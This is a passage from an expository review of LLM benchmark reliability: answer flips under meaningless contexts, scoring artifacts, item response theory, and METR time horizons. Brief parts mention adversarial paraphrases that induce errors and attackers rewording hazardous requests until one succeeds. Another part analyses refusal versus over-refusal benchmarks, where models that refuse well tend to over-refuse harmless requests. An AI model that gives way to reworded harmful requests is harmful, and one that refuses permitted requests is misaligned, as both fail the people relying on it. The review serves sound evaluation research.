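| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.5's score moved by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, while its worst-hit tenth lost between 4.3 and 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3 lost only 3.0 points overall on GPQA but 53.2 in its worst-hit tenth. That is like going from nine right answers in ten to fewer than four. (On GPQA, a tenth is only 19 questions, so these figures are imprecise.)

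Results on most questions barely changed. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most together accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change. A customer whose questions all fall in the stable middle would notice nothing, but one who keeps asking a question from the most degraded tenth could find that a model that used to work no longer does.

The new errors were mostly ordinary. Zhang and colleagues had a model classify GPT-5.4's new errors, and it labeled 62% of those on MMLU-Pro as calculation mistakes and 96% of those on SimpleQA as factual errors. One question was to calculate 22 / 2 + 9. Without added context, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then calculated the answer and corrected it to 20. After a meaningless context, it chose 19 and did not correct it.

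These figures may understate the effect of any one context. Δ is an average over ten contexts, so it can be near zero for a question even when some contexts help and others hurt. Two answers per context are too few to measure each context's effect well.

### Which items change

The fragile questions mostly differ from model to model. The correlation between two models' Δs, averaged over all pairs of models, was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, two models' worst-hit tenths, each a list of 50 questions, shared about eight questions, compared with the five or so expected if the lists were unrelated.

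Noise could hide a real correlation between two models' Δs, so Zhang and colleagues checked how repeatable each model's Δs were. They split the answers at random into two halves and computed the Δs from each. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the halves averaged 0.73, high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

A tester therefore can't reuse one model's list of fragile questions for another model. The list may not even hold for the same model after further training. A separate test on the older MMLU benchmark found a correlation of only 0.01 between a Gemma model's Δs before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Removing badly written questions wouldn't help either, since three models' ratings of how ambiguous each question was did not predict its Δ. The lack of correlation between models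 does have one advantage, because the same context will seldom disrupt a second model's answer to the same question. The two models may still share errors that have nothing to do with context.

A model's own uncertainty is a slightly better guide to how much a context will change its answers. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right without a context, so it is highest when the model is right half the time. Its correlation with the size of the change (Δ²) was 0.21, with the two quantities calculated from separate answers so that they didn't share noise. With this many answers, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. The correlation with the direction of the change was close to zero. Repeated runs can therefore help a little in predicting whether an answer will change in a new context, but not whether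 it will get better or worse.

### Longer contexts and more reasoning

Real contexts are rarely random letters, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, unrelated web pages and conversations in which the model had answered 20 other questions. All three caused instability in GPT-5.4, and the conversations caused the most. The Δs from different kinds of context had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so the questions affected by each kind partly overlapped.

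Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also changes which questions are affected. For GPT-5.4, the Δs at 10 and 100 tokens correlated at 0.59, but those at 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08. A test with short prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model answers the same question at the end of a long document or a long agent session.

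Reasoning makes the models much more stable, and people now often use them with reasoning on. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly as stable as GPT-5.5. Raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce losses in the worst tail for either model. In GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, an instruction to think step by step cut the loss in the worst-hit tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. That difference makes sense if thinking longer corrects arithmetic slips more easily than wrongly recalled facts.

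The benefit of step-by-step reasoning may not extend to prompts with typos, missing words or extra spaces. Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop in score on such prompts only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

### Is rigid scoring to blame?

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. It scored the answers first with conventional programs and then with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

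The scoring method made a large difference for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The conventional method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without using the text it writes. Under this method, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. On MATH, where the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable scores.

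This is a serious objection to the early studies. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared option probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on many of their tasks, so some of their largest swings probably came from the scoring rather than from differences in what the models would have told a user.

But the objection is about averages, and Hua and colleagues' data show that single items are less stable. For each benchmark, they had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same for all 12 templates on 73% of the questions, which they take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But it changed at least once on the other 27%, and on GPQA it changed on 48%. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's average hardly moved, the verdict changed on 14%. The models answered each question only once per template, so some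 of these changes may be variation between runs, though the models always picked the most probable token.

Rigid scoring can't explain the results of Zhang and colleagues either. They used a language model to identify the final answer in each response, and any random grading errors would also appear in the noise estimate.

Another possible artifact is a paraphrase that changes the question. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) looked for such paraphrases by finding rewordings that most models failed despite passing the original. It found 4 faulty paraphrases in 129 groups in MathCheck, a published benchmark, and removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth. In an audit of 15 paraphrases of one type from the paper's own data, 7 were wrong. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, and agreement that both asked the same thing was 92–98%, depending on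 the benchmark. When a question has several rewordings, even a few faulty ones per hundred could produce a noticeable share of the mixed results. The nonsense experiment avoids this problem because the question never changes.

### Do better models stop flipping?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that consistency follows from mastering a task, so researchers could spend less effort measuring it separately. They ran nine open models on 100 items from each of six benchmarks, in 24 set-ups that combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of added noise and two temperatures. An item counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, they were 95–97% accurate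 and consistent on 81–94% of items.

They consider this far better than chance, since their random baseline for IMDB is only 33–54%. But the baseline is calculated as if every item had the same chance of success, like model A in the first section. Model B, which always fails on the same items, would be fully consistent at any accuracy. For a model like C, whose success rates follow the U-shaped curve that Wang fitted, the chance of 24 successes in a row is about 83% at 95% accuracy and 89% at 97%, both within the observed range. The IMDB result is therefore about what one would expect if some reviews are easy and a few are hard, and special robustness isn't needed to explain it.

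Thomas and Thomas asked models whether theorems were true, using about six rewordings of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86% accurate and got every version right for 50% of the theorems. DeepSeek V3 was 96.4% accurate and got every version right for 82%. If each answer were independent, accuracy alone would give 0.86⁶ = 40% and 0.964⁶ = 80%, which accounts for most of the gap between the two models.

The models differed widely in consistency even on the 43 theorems that all of them got right in the standard wording. Rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 2 of these and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 18. More accurate models still tended to change fewer answers. Every theorem in the test is true, so a model that tends to say "true" looks more consistent than it is.

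Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar gap. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but one model was consistent on 78% of the items and the other on 56%.

More capable models tend to be more stable. Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen models were more consistent, and GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that Zhang and colleagues ran without reasoning. But training that raises a model's score can also make it less stable. Post-training raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from 58.5% to 78.5% on MMLU, while the loss in its worst-hit tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. That test measured the probability of the correct option instead of using repeated answers. Post-training may push these probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which would make each change of answer look larger.

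Consistent answers under ordinary rewordings are also weak evidence of how a model handles the worst one. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. The training targeted one small Qwen model, but the paraphrases also worked on larger models from other families. Stronger models made fewer errors on a single paraphrase but still failed when the test counted the worst of several. An attacker can likewise reword a hazardous request many times and needs only one version to work.

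## What does item response theory say about a single answer?

A benchmark average counts an easy question and a hard one equally. Psychologists who design school and aptitude tests developed item response theory to deal with this problem. It is a family of statistical formulas that predict the result on a question, or item, from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Researchers now apply it to AI by treating each language model as a test-taker.

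### From ability and difficulty to a chance of success

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It starts from the odds of success, p / (1 − p), and assumes that they equal the test-taker's strength divided by the item's resistance. Doubling the strength then doubles the odds on every item. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

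log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. The two-parameter model gives each item a second property, its discrimination a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Plotting p against ability for one item produces an S-shaped item curve. Its height is 50% where ability equals b, and its slope there is a/4. With a discrimination of 1.2, an extra 0.1 of ability near that point adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success. With a discrimination near zero the curve is almost flat, so strong and weak test-takers do about equally well. (On a four-option question, guessing keeps the real curve from falling much below 25%, and a three-parameter model adds a floor for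 this.)

Suppose a language model has an ability of 1 and faces two items, both with a discrimination of 1.2. The first has a difficulty of 0, so a(θ − b) is 1.2 and p is 1 / (1 + 0.30), or 77%. The second has a difficulty of 2, so a(θ − b) is −1.2 and p is 1 / (1 + 3.32), or 23%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the model's expected score would be 50%, which isn't its chance of answering either kind correctly. The formula gives each item its own probability, but even if the ability, discrimination and difficulty values are exactly right, nearly one in four answers to the easier item will be wrong on average, and the formula can't be used to tell which ones.

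A tester estimates the numbers from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Software searches for the abilities and item properties that make the table most probable. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 1 has meaning only relative to the other models and items in the table.

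In the Rasch model, an AI model's ability estimate depends only on how many items it got right, because θ enters the table's log probability only through θ × (number right) and a term that doesn't depend on the answers. Models A and B from the first section each got 900 of the same 1,000 items right, so they get the same ability estimate and, on any given item, the same predicted chance of answering correctly. But A's actual chance is 90% on every item, while B's is 100% on some items and 0% on the rest.

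### Two meanings of 77%

Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, distinguishes two readings of the probability in these formulas. In the "stochastic subject" reading, 77% is one test-taker's chance of success, so that person would succeed on about 77 of 100 independent attempts. In the random sampling reading, 77% is the share of test-takers with this ability who get the item right. This can mean that 77% of them always get it right and the other 23% always get it wrong, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden explain in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003).

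Both readings predict the same data if each test-taker answers once. But for anyone relying on a particular language model, they differ in the same way as models A and B. Under the first reading, asking again can fix a wrong answer. Under the second, it can't, and the 77% reflects only our ignorance of which group the model belongs to.

The two readings give the same number if every test-taker with a given ability has the same chance of answering the item correctly. Psychometricians call this assumption local homogeneity. Borsboom and colleagues point out that it doesn't follow from the theory's other assumptions and that nobody can test it on people, because people remember questions they have seen. A proper test would require erasing the person's memory after each attempt.

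A language model normally starts each session with no memory of the last one. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that this makes roughly independent repeats much easier to arrange, although separate sessions don't guarantee independence. In the stochastic subject reading, the chance of a correct answer is the per-item success probability p. Testers can measure p for a language model, as Xu and Wu did with 50 answers per item, and then check whether models of equal ability have the same p.

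### From groups to individuals

Without such a check, generalizing from groups to individuals is, in the words of Borsboom and colleagues, "little more than an article of faith". Research on people gives reasons to doubt it. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) illustrates this with typing. People who type faster make fewer mistakes because they have more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

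They then compared groups with individuals in six datasets, in which participants repeatedly reported moods and symptoms or had their heart rate measured. Group and individual averages agreed to some degree, but the variance was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. Relationships between variables could also differ. *Person, Population, Mechanism* gives an example from the same data: people who felt more fear also avoided more situations, but in some individuals fear and avoidance were not linked over time, and a few tended to avoid less when they were more afraid.

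Group results carry over to individuals when the process is ergodic, which requires that everyone follows the same process and that it stays stable over time. The psychologist Peter Molenaar set out the mathematics for human subjects in 2004. Unlike a person's moods, a language model's fixed weights don't change, so the model should meet the stability condition more easily, as long as its operator doesn't change the software around it. The same-process condition is harder to meet. Zhang and colleagues found that a meaningless context disrupts different questions in different models, which is one sign that the models don't all follow the same process. The human studies concern feelings and bodily measurements, so although they are a warning for AI testing, they can't be used to estimate the size of the errors.

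### Do language models fit the assumptions?

The formulas assume that a single number can describe a test-taker's ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. For pairs of benchmarks, they fitted a Rasch model twice, once with a shared ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the fifth of the results they had held back.

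For pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label, such as two reasoning tests, using separate abilities improved the AUROC by only 0.012 on average. For a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, the improvement was 0.011. A single ability therefore predicts answers on capability tests almost as well as separate abilities do. But the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so the gap between weak and strong models probably outweighs any other differences between them. Someone choosing between two models of similar strength needs to know the smaller differences that a single number leaves out. A position paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), examines results from 72 models on MMLU-Pro for such differences and describes four dimensions. These seem to correspond more to kinds of thinking, such as multi-step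 calculation and recall of facts, than to school subjects.

Another assumption is that items are independent once ability is known, so a model's result on one item gives no further help in predicting its result on another. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a violation in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. In one of these tasks, Web of Lies, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for the other 128. A model called BgGPT got all the "Yes" items right and all the "No" items wrong, while another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse.

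A Rasch model fitted to this task alone would give the two models almost the same ability and a roughly 50% chance of answering a typical item correctly. But their results are opposite on every item and completely predictable from the answer key.

Reliable estimates also require many independent test-takers. Test publishers can recruit thousands of people, but AI researchers often have only tens of models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on a benchmark and report a two-parameter analysis for it in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. If 12 of 24 equally able models get an item right, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such models that would get it right runs from about 30% to 70%. As Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated queries reduce noise in each model's result but add no new test-takers.

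Luo and colleagues had 1,348 models, but many language models are variants of the same base model or learned from similar data, so the effective number is smaller. It is somewhat reassuring that the estimated difficulty and discrimination of MMLU-Pro items barely changed when the position paper's analysis left out all the models from any one of the five largest developers (correlations with the full results were above 0.988). The paper notes that this doesn't prove the models are independent.

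### A fixed ranking on every item

Under the Rasch model, if a new language model has higher ability than the one it replaces, it must have a higher chance of success on every item. This is because p rises with θ − b, which is larger for the new model whatever the difficulty b is. The same is true of the two-parameter model as long as a is positive, since it only multiplies θ − b by a. In the two-parameter model, however, the order of two items can change with ability, so one item can be harder than another for weak language models but easier for strong ones.

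Xu and Wu's results refute this, at least for individual models. A single flip from right to wrong may be chance, but their 50 answers per model showed reliable gains and reliable losses in every upgrade, and no pair of abilities can produce both. Allowing negative discrimination wouldn't help much, because it reverses the ranking on an item for all models at once.

Under the random sampling reading, an item curve describes only the share of successes among models of equal ability. An individual model can then do worse than a weaker one on some items, so the regressions don't contradict the curve. But on this reading the curve doesn't give any individual model's chance of success, which someone who relies on one model needs to know.

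### A map of models and items

Luo and colleagues use a formula that lets each model have its own strengths and weaknesses. The latent space item response model places every language model and every item at a point on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability + easiness − distance

Two models of equal ability can have different chances of success on the same item. If ability plus easiness is 1.5, a model at a distance of 0.5 from the item has a 73% chance of success, and one at a distance of 2.5 has a 27% chance. On an item elsewhere on the map, the second model can have the higher chance. The software estimates all the positions from the table of right and wrong answers, without using the text of the questions.

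The researchers applied this to 5,761 BBH items. One pair of models in the data shows why a common ranking fails. A small Phi-3 model got 3,253 items right and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 3,239, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. That number alone proves little, since two models with a 56% chance of getting each item right would disagree on about 2,800 by luck. The differences between tasks are much harder to explain by luck. On 250 questions about the order of adjectives, Phi scored 92.0% and DeepSeek 56.0%. On 250 about geometric shapes, Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%.

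On the map, items from the same task often clustered by correct answer, with the "Yes" items apart from the "No" items. Part of this pattern comes from how testers score the answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, the same prompt produced more pronounced clusters when the scoring program compared the probabilities of the option letters than when it compared those of the full option texts. Some of a model's apparent strength on particular items may therefore come from a tendency to favour certain answers, combined with a scoring method that rewards it.

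Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost on each kind of correct answer. Removing this effect from the scores moved Phi from 396th to 814th place among the 1,348 models and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. These new places can't be taken as the true ones, because in the 18-model experiment, which had a ranking based on the full option texts for comparison, the same kind of adjustment lowered the correlation between the rankings from 0.98 to 0.90.

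The map also improves prediction slightly. In a test with 100 models, the researchers hid about a tenth of the results and predicted them from the rest. A formula that already allowed for each model's record on each task and correct answer gave the actual result a typical probability of 70.2%. Adding the map raised this to 71.7%, with an improvement in all ten repetitions. (Both percentages are geometric means calculated from the reported losses.) The hidden results came from models and questions already in the table, and a new question can't be placed on the map until some models have answered it.

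### Using probabilities as answers

A table of 1s and 0s loses information. On a multiple-choice question, a model gets a 1 whether it gives the right option a probability of 51% or 99%. Fractional-response models put the probability itself in the table. In the usual calculation, each result y is 1 or 0 and adds y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) to the quantity that the software maximises, where p is the probability of a correct answer predicted by the item response model. Takayama and Shimizu let y be any number from 0 to 1. The estimates remain valid as long as y equals p on average, so the same calculation can combine results from models that reveal their probabilities with results from models that don't.

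In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities made the item estimates more precise than adding the same number of models with only right or wrong answers. But when the sample already contained precise probabilities, adding noisier right-or-wrong answers with equal weight sometimes increased the error.

This approach is weakest in assuming that both kinds of data measure the same chance. A model may give option B a low probability at the start and still choose it after a page of reasoning. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards, the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two ways of testing. An ability estimate therefore depends on the test procedure as well as the model, much as p depends on the prompt and the grading rule.

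### Faulty items

A better model sometimes does worse on an item because the item is flawed. If the answer key is wrong, for instance, models that know the right answer lose the point. Test designers look for such items by calculating the correlation between success on an item and the total score on all the others, a simple measure of discrimination. An earlier version of *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this correlation for 567 MMLU items and 66 models. One item had a correlation of 0.84, so it separated strong models from weak ones well. Another had a correlation of −0.07. A third had a correlation of −0.45, so strong models tended to do worse on it than weak ones.

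In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used repeated answers to look for the same problem. They ranked six models by overall benchmark score and had each model answer every item 20 times. If an item works as intended, a higher-ranked model should be at least as likely to answer it correctly as a lower-ranked one. Suppose the six models, from worst to best, get 2, 6, 14, 5, 18 and 20 answers right. The third and fourth counts are out of order, so the closest sequence that never falls replaces both with their average, 9.5. The researchers measured how much worse this smoothed sequence fits the data than the raw counts do, and flagged the item if a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

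They repeated this with three sets of models. The table gives the percentage of items they flagged.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K | 8.9 | 3.8 | 28.1 |
| PopQA | 20.0 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| TriviaQA | 25.3 | 25.8 | 37.0 |
| MMLU | 31.8 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| GPQA | 56.3 | 48.2 | 57.6 |

The procedure aims to flag at most 5% of sound items by mistake, so the lowest figures could be due to chance, but those for GPQA clearly aren't. When Hu and colleagues inspected flagged items, they found duplicate options, wrong reference answers and a question that didn't make clear whom it was about. They also found an error in their own software for extracting reference answers. They describe only one case per benchmark, so it's unclear how many of the flagged items are faulty.

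It seems unlikely that half of GPQA is flawed. Some of the models were small and may have favoured particular option letters on questions they couldn't answer, so their success would depend on where the right option was placed. Other flags may reflect real strengths of models with lower overall scores. It is therefore better to read a flagged item before deciding whether to delete it, since deleting every item on which the ranking fails would remove the evidence that models have different strengths.

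An item can also be correct and still measure the wrong thing. The position paper examined simple deduction puzzles in which each kind of animal is afraid of another, and the model must work out what a particular animal fears. The items fell into three clusters according to the answer. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. Success apparently depended partly on which animals a model tended to name. A model might favor "wolf", for example, because wolves are commonly feared.

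### What refusal benchmarks have in common

Desai and colleagues also compared shared and separate abilities on safety tests. A refusal benchmark measures whether a model declines harmful requests, and an over-refusal benchmark measures whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Using separate abilities instead of a shared one improved the AUROC by 0.021 on average for two refusal benchmarks and by 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks. For a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark, the improvement was 0.062, the largest for any combination of concepts in the study. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal.

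The two kinds of test may measure two separate traits, but a single trait, such as caution, could produce the same gap if it helps on harmful requests and hurts on harmless ones. Such a trait would break the Rasch model's assumption that more ability helps on every item. In either case, one "safety" score that adds up results from both kinds of test would hide whether a model fails by complying too often or by refusing too often.

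Even benchmarks with the same safety label often rank models differently. Correlations between model rankings on different refusal benchmarks varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. Across the refusal, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. For example, one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which models write full answers. Desai and colleagues caution that low agreement doesn't make a benchmark bad, since safety may have several parts that vary independently. But it makes a high score on one refusal benchmark weak evidence of how a model will respond to a request from another.

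### Publishing results item by item

All of these analyses need each model's result on each item, but developers often discard these results or keep them private once they have the average. Jiang and colleagues compare this to reporting an exam average without the evidence needed to judge the questions. The revised position paper argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should also release the items, test conditions, model responses and individual scores, wherever this is legal and ethical. To show this is feasible, the project behind the paper built OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

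With such data, a customer could look up the items most like their own requests and see which ones a new model version gets wrong. They could estimate p only if the release also included repeated answers to the same item.

The main objection to releasing item-level data is contamination. Published test items can end up in the training data of new models, which may then score well by remembering the answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers can filter out test items more easily when they know which items to look for, and that outsiders can check the responses for suspicious patterns. It also proposes keeping some items secret, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication. The paper acknowledges that these safeguards are not yet proven. Someone must also convert and check the data, but nobody has to run the models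 again because the responses already exist.

Publishing hazardous requests carries a more serious risk, because a record of which wording drew a harmful answer from which model would help attackers, and the answers might contain dangerous instructions. Fitting a Rasch model or drawing a map requires only the table of results, so a tester could publish scores under item numbers and show the text only to verified researchers. Outsiders could then count how many results flipped between two versions of a model, but without the text they couldn't check whether an item that strong models keep failing is a real hazard or a harmless request with a faulty grading rule.

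## Can success or failure on a new question be predicted?

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from the results of models that have already answered it. A new question has no such results, so any prediction of whether a model will answer it correctly must rely on the question itself. The simplest guess is that questions that are easy for people are also easy for models.

### What people find easy

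Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested this guess on the language models of the time in a 2024 *Nature* paper. Models that solved hard questions still failed some easy ones in the same field, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) lists this unevenness among the limits on predicting a model's success.

There is also evidence that people are poor at predicting whether a model will succeed. In a forecasting quiz by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, players did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would solve a given problem. In another study, people who had already used a model overestimated how well it would answer later questions, especially when the model was large and mistakes had serious consequences. The models in these studies are long obsolete, so their error rates have little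 relevance today. More recent work bases predictions on how long a task takes people, rather than on their impressions of the model.

### Task length as a difficulty scale

METR, a nonprofit, has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade each one. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times skilled professionals took in their successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. Each agent tries each task six times.

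For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts success from length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length, α is higher for stronger agents, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response formula with length in place of difficulty. Its advantage is that people can estimate a new task's length before any model has tried it.

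The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that when METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, the two horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve. From the longer horizon to the shorter, the task length halves about two and a half times and the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.76. GPT-5 would have a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

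By the same curve, its chance of success would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Horizons have since grown much longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally, because the agents were close to solving everything in the test. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours from version 1.1 is unreliable.

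The lengths of the long tasks are also the least certain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 if the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a particular task needs the horizon itself.

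In November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One new task was to design an evaluation that METR's researchers could use. The researchers judged none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. How long such work takes a person is probably a poor guide to whether a model can do it.

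### What length leaves out

An agent with a horizon of about two hours could have an even chance on every two-hour task, like model A in the first section but with a lower score, or it could always solve half of these tasks and never solve the other half, like model B. METR reports that GPT-5 falls between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

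Judged by length alone, each of these tasks has a roughly 50% chance of success. That is about right on average, but on two tasks in three the outcome was the same in all six runs, though six runs are too few to show that an outcome is certain. If we take the observed success rates at face value, at most a third of the variance in these results is within tasks, and the rest comes from differences between tasks that people complete in similar times.

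Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 228 tasks and 26 models. If task length determined the probability of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

To account for this, they fitted a model in which a task's difficulty has three parts:

- a value that depends on its length, through a curve that may bend
- an adjustment that it shares with similar tasks
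- an adjustment of its own

They still needed another term, because repeated runs of one agent on one task gave more similar results than the agent's ability and the task's difficulty could explain. Some agents are better or worse at particular tasks than their general ability suggests, much as Xu and Wu found for individual questions. For a new kind of task, nobody knows the two adjustments or the agent's particular strengths, so the prediction must average over all of them, which pulls it towards the middle.

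The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In this range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for the agents, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours makes a task much harder. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on groups of similar tasks that they had left out of the fitting, and it predicted the results better than METR's straight line on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement was for agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are now old. But predictions for newer agents could go wrong in the same way, since there could be another flat stretch among tasks longer than those in the test.

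Overall, task length predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks but much less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work on video understanding and a 2026 study of a broad range of paid work, both of which found only a weak link between the time people take and whether AI succeeds.

The tasks in the test are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted scores on a general index into METR's units, and the companies may count success differently. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a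 gap in the same direction at the research organisation Epoch AI. None of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on its own work, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capability.

### Why an average cannot pick out the failures

People who have only a model's benchmark score sometimes use it to predict the result on each new question, so a model that scores 90% is given a 90% chance every time. Because every question gets the same prediction, this method is no better than a coin toss at telling successes from failures.

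AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, with a tie counted as half. Using a model's average score as its predicted chance of success on every question produces only ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the average is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. That average can't predict which of two AIME problems the model is more likely to solve, even if one is known to be very easy and the other very hard.

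How much better a predictor could do depends on how the model's success probabilities vary between items. Suppose a predictor knew the success probability, p, exactly for every item. Its AUROC would be 1 for model B, which always gets the same items right. For model A, whose p is 0.9 everywhere, it would still be 0.5, because nothing distinguishes the items that fail from the others. For model C, whose success rates follow the U-shaped curve that Wang fitted, it would be 0.96. If real models resemble C, nearly all of their failures are predictable in principle, and the difficulty is finding p without running each item many times.

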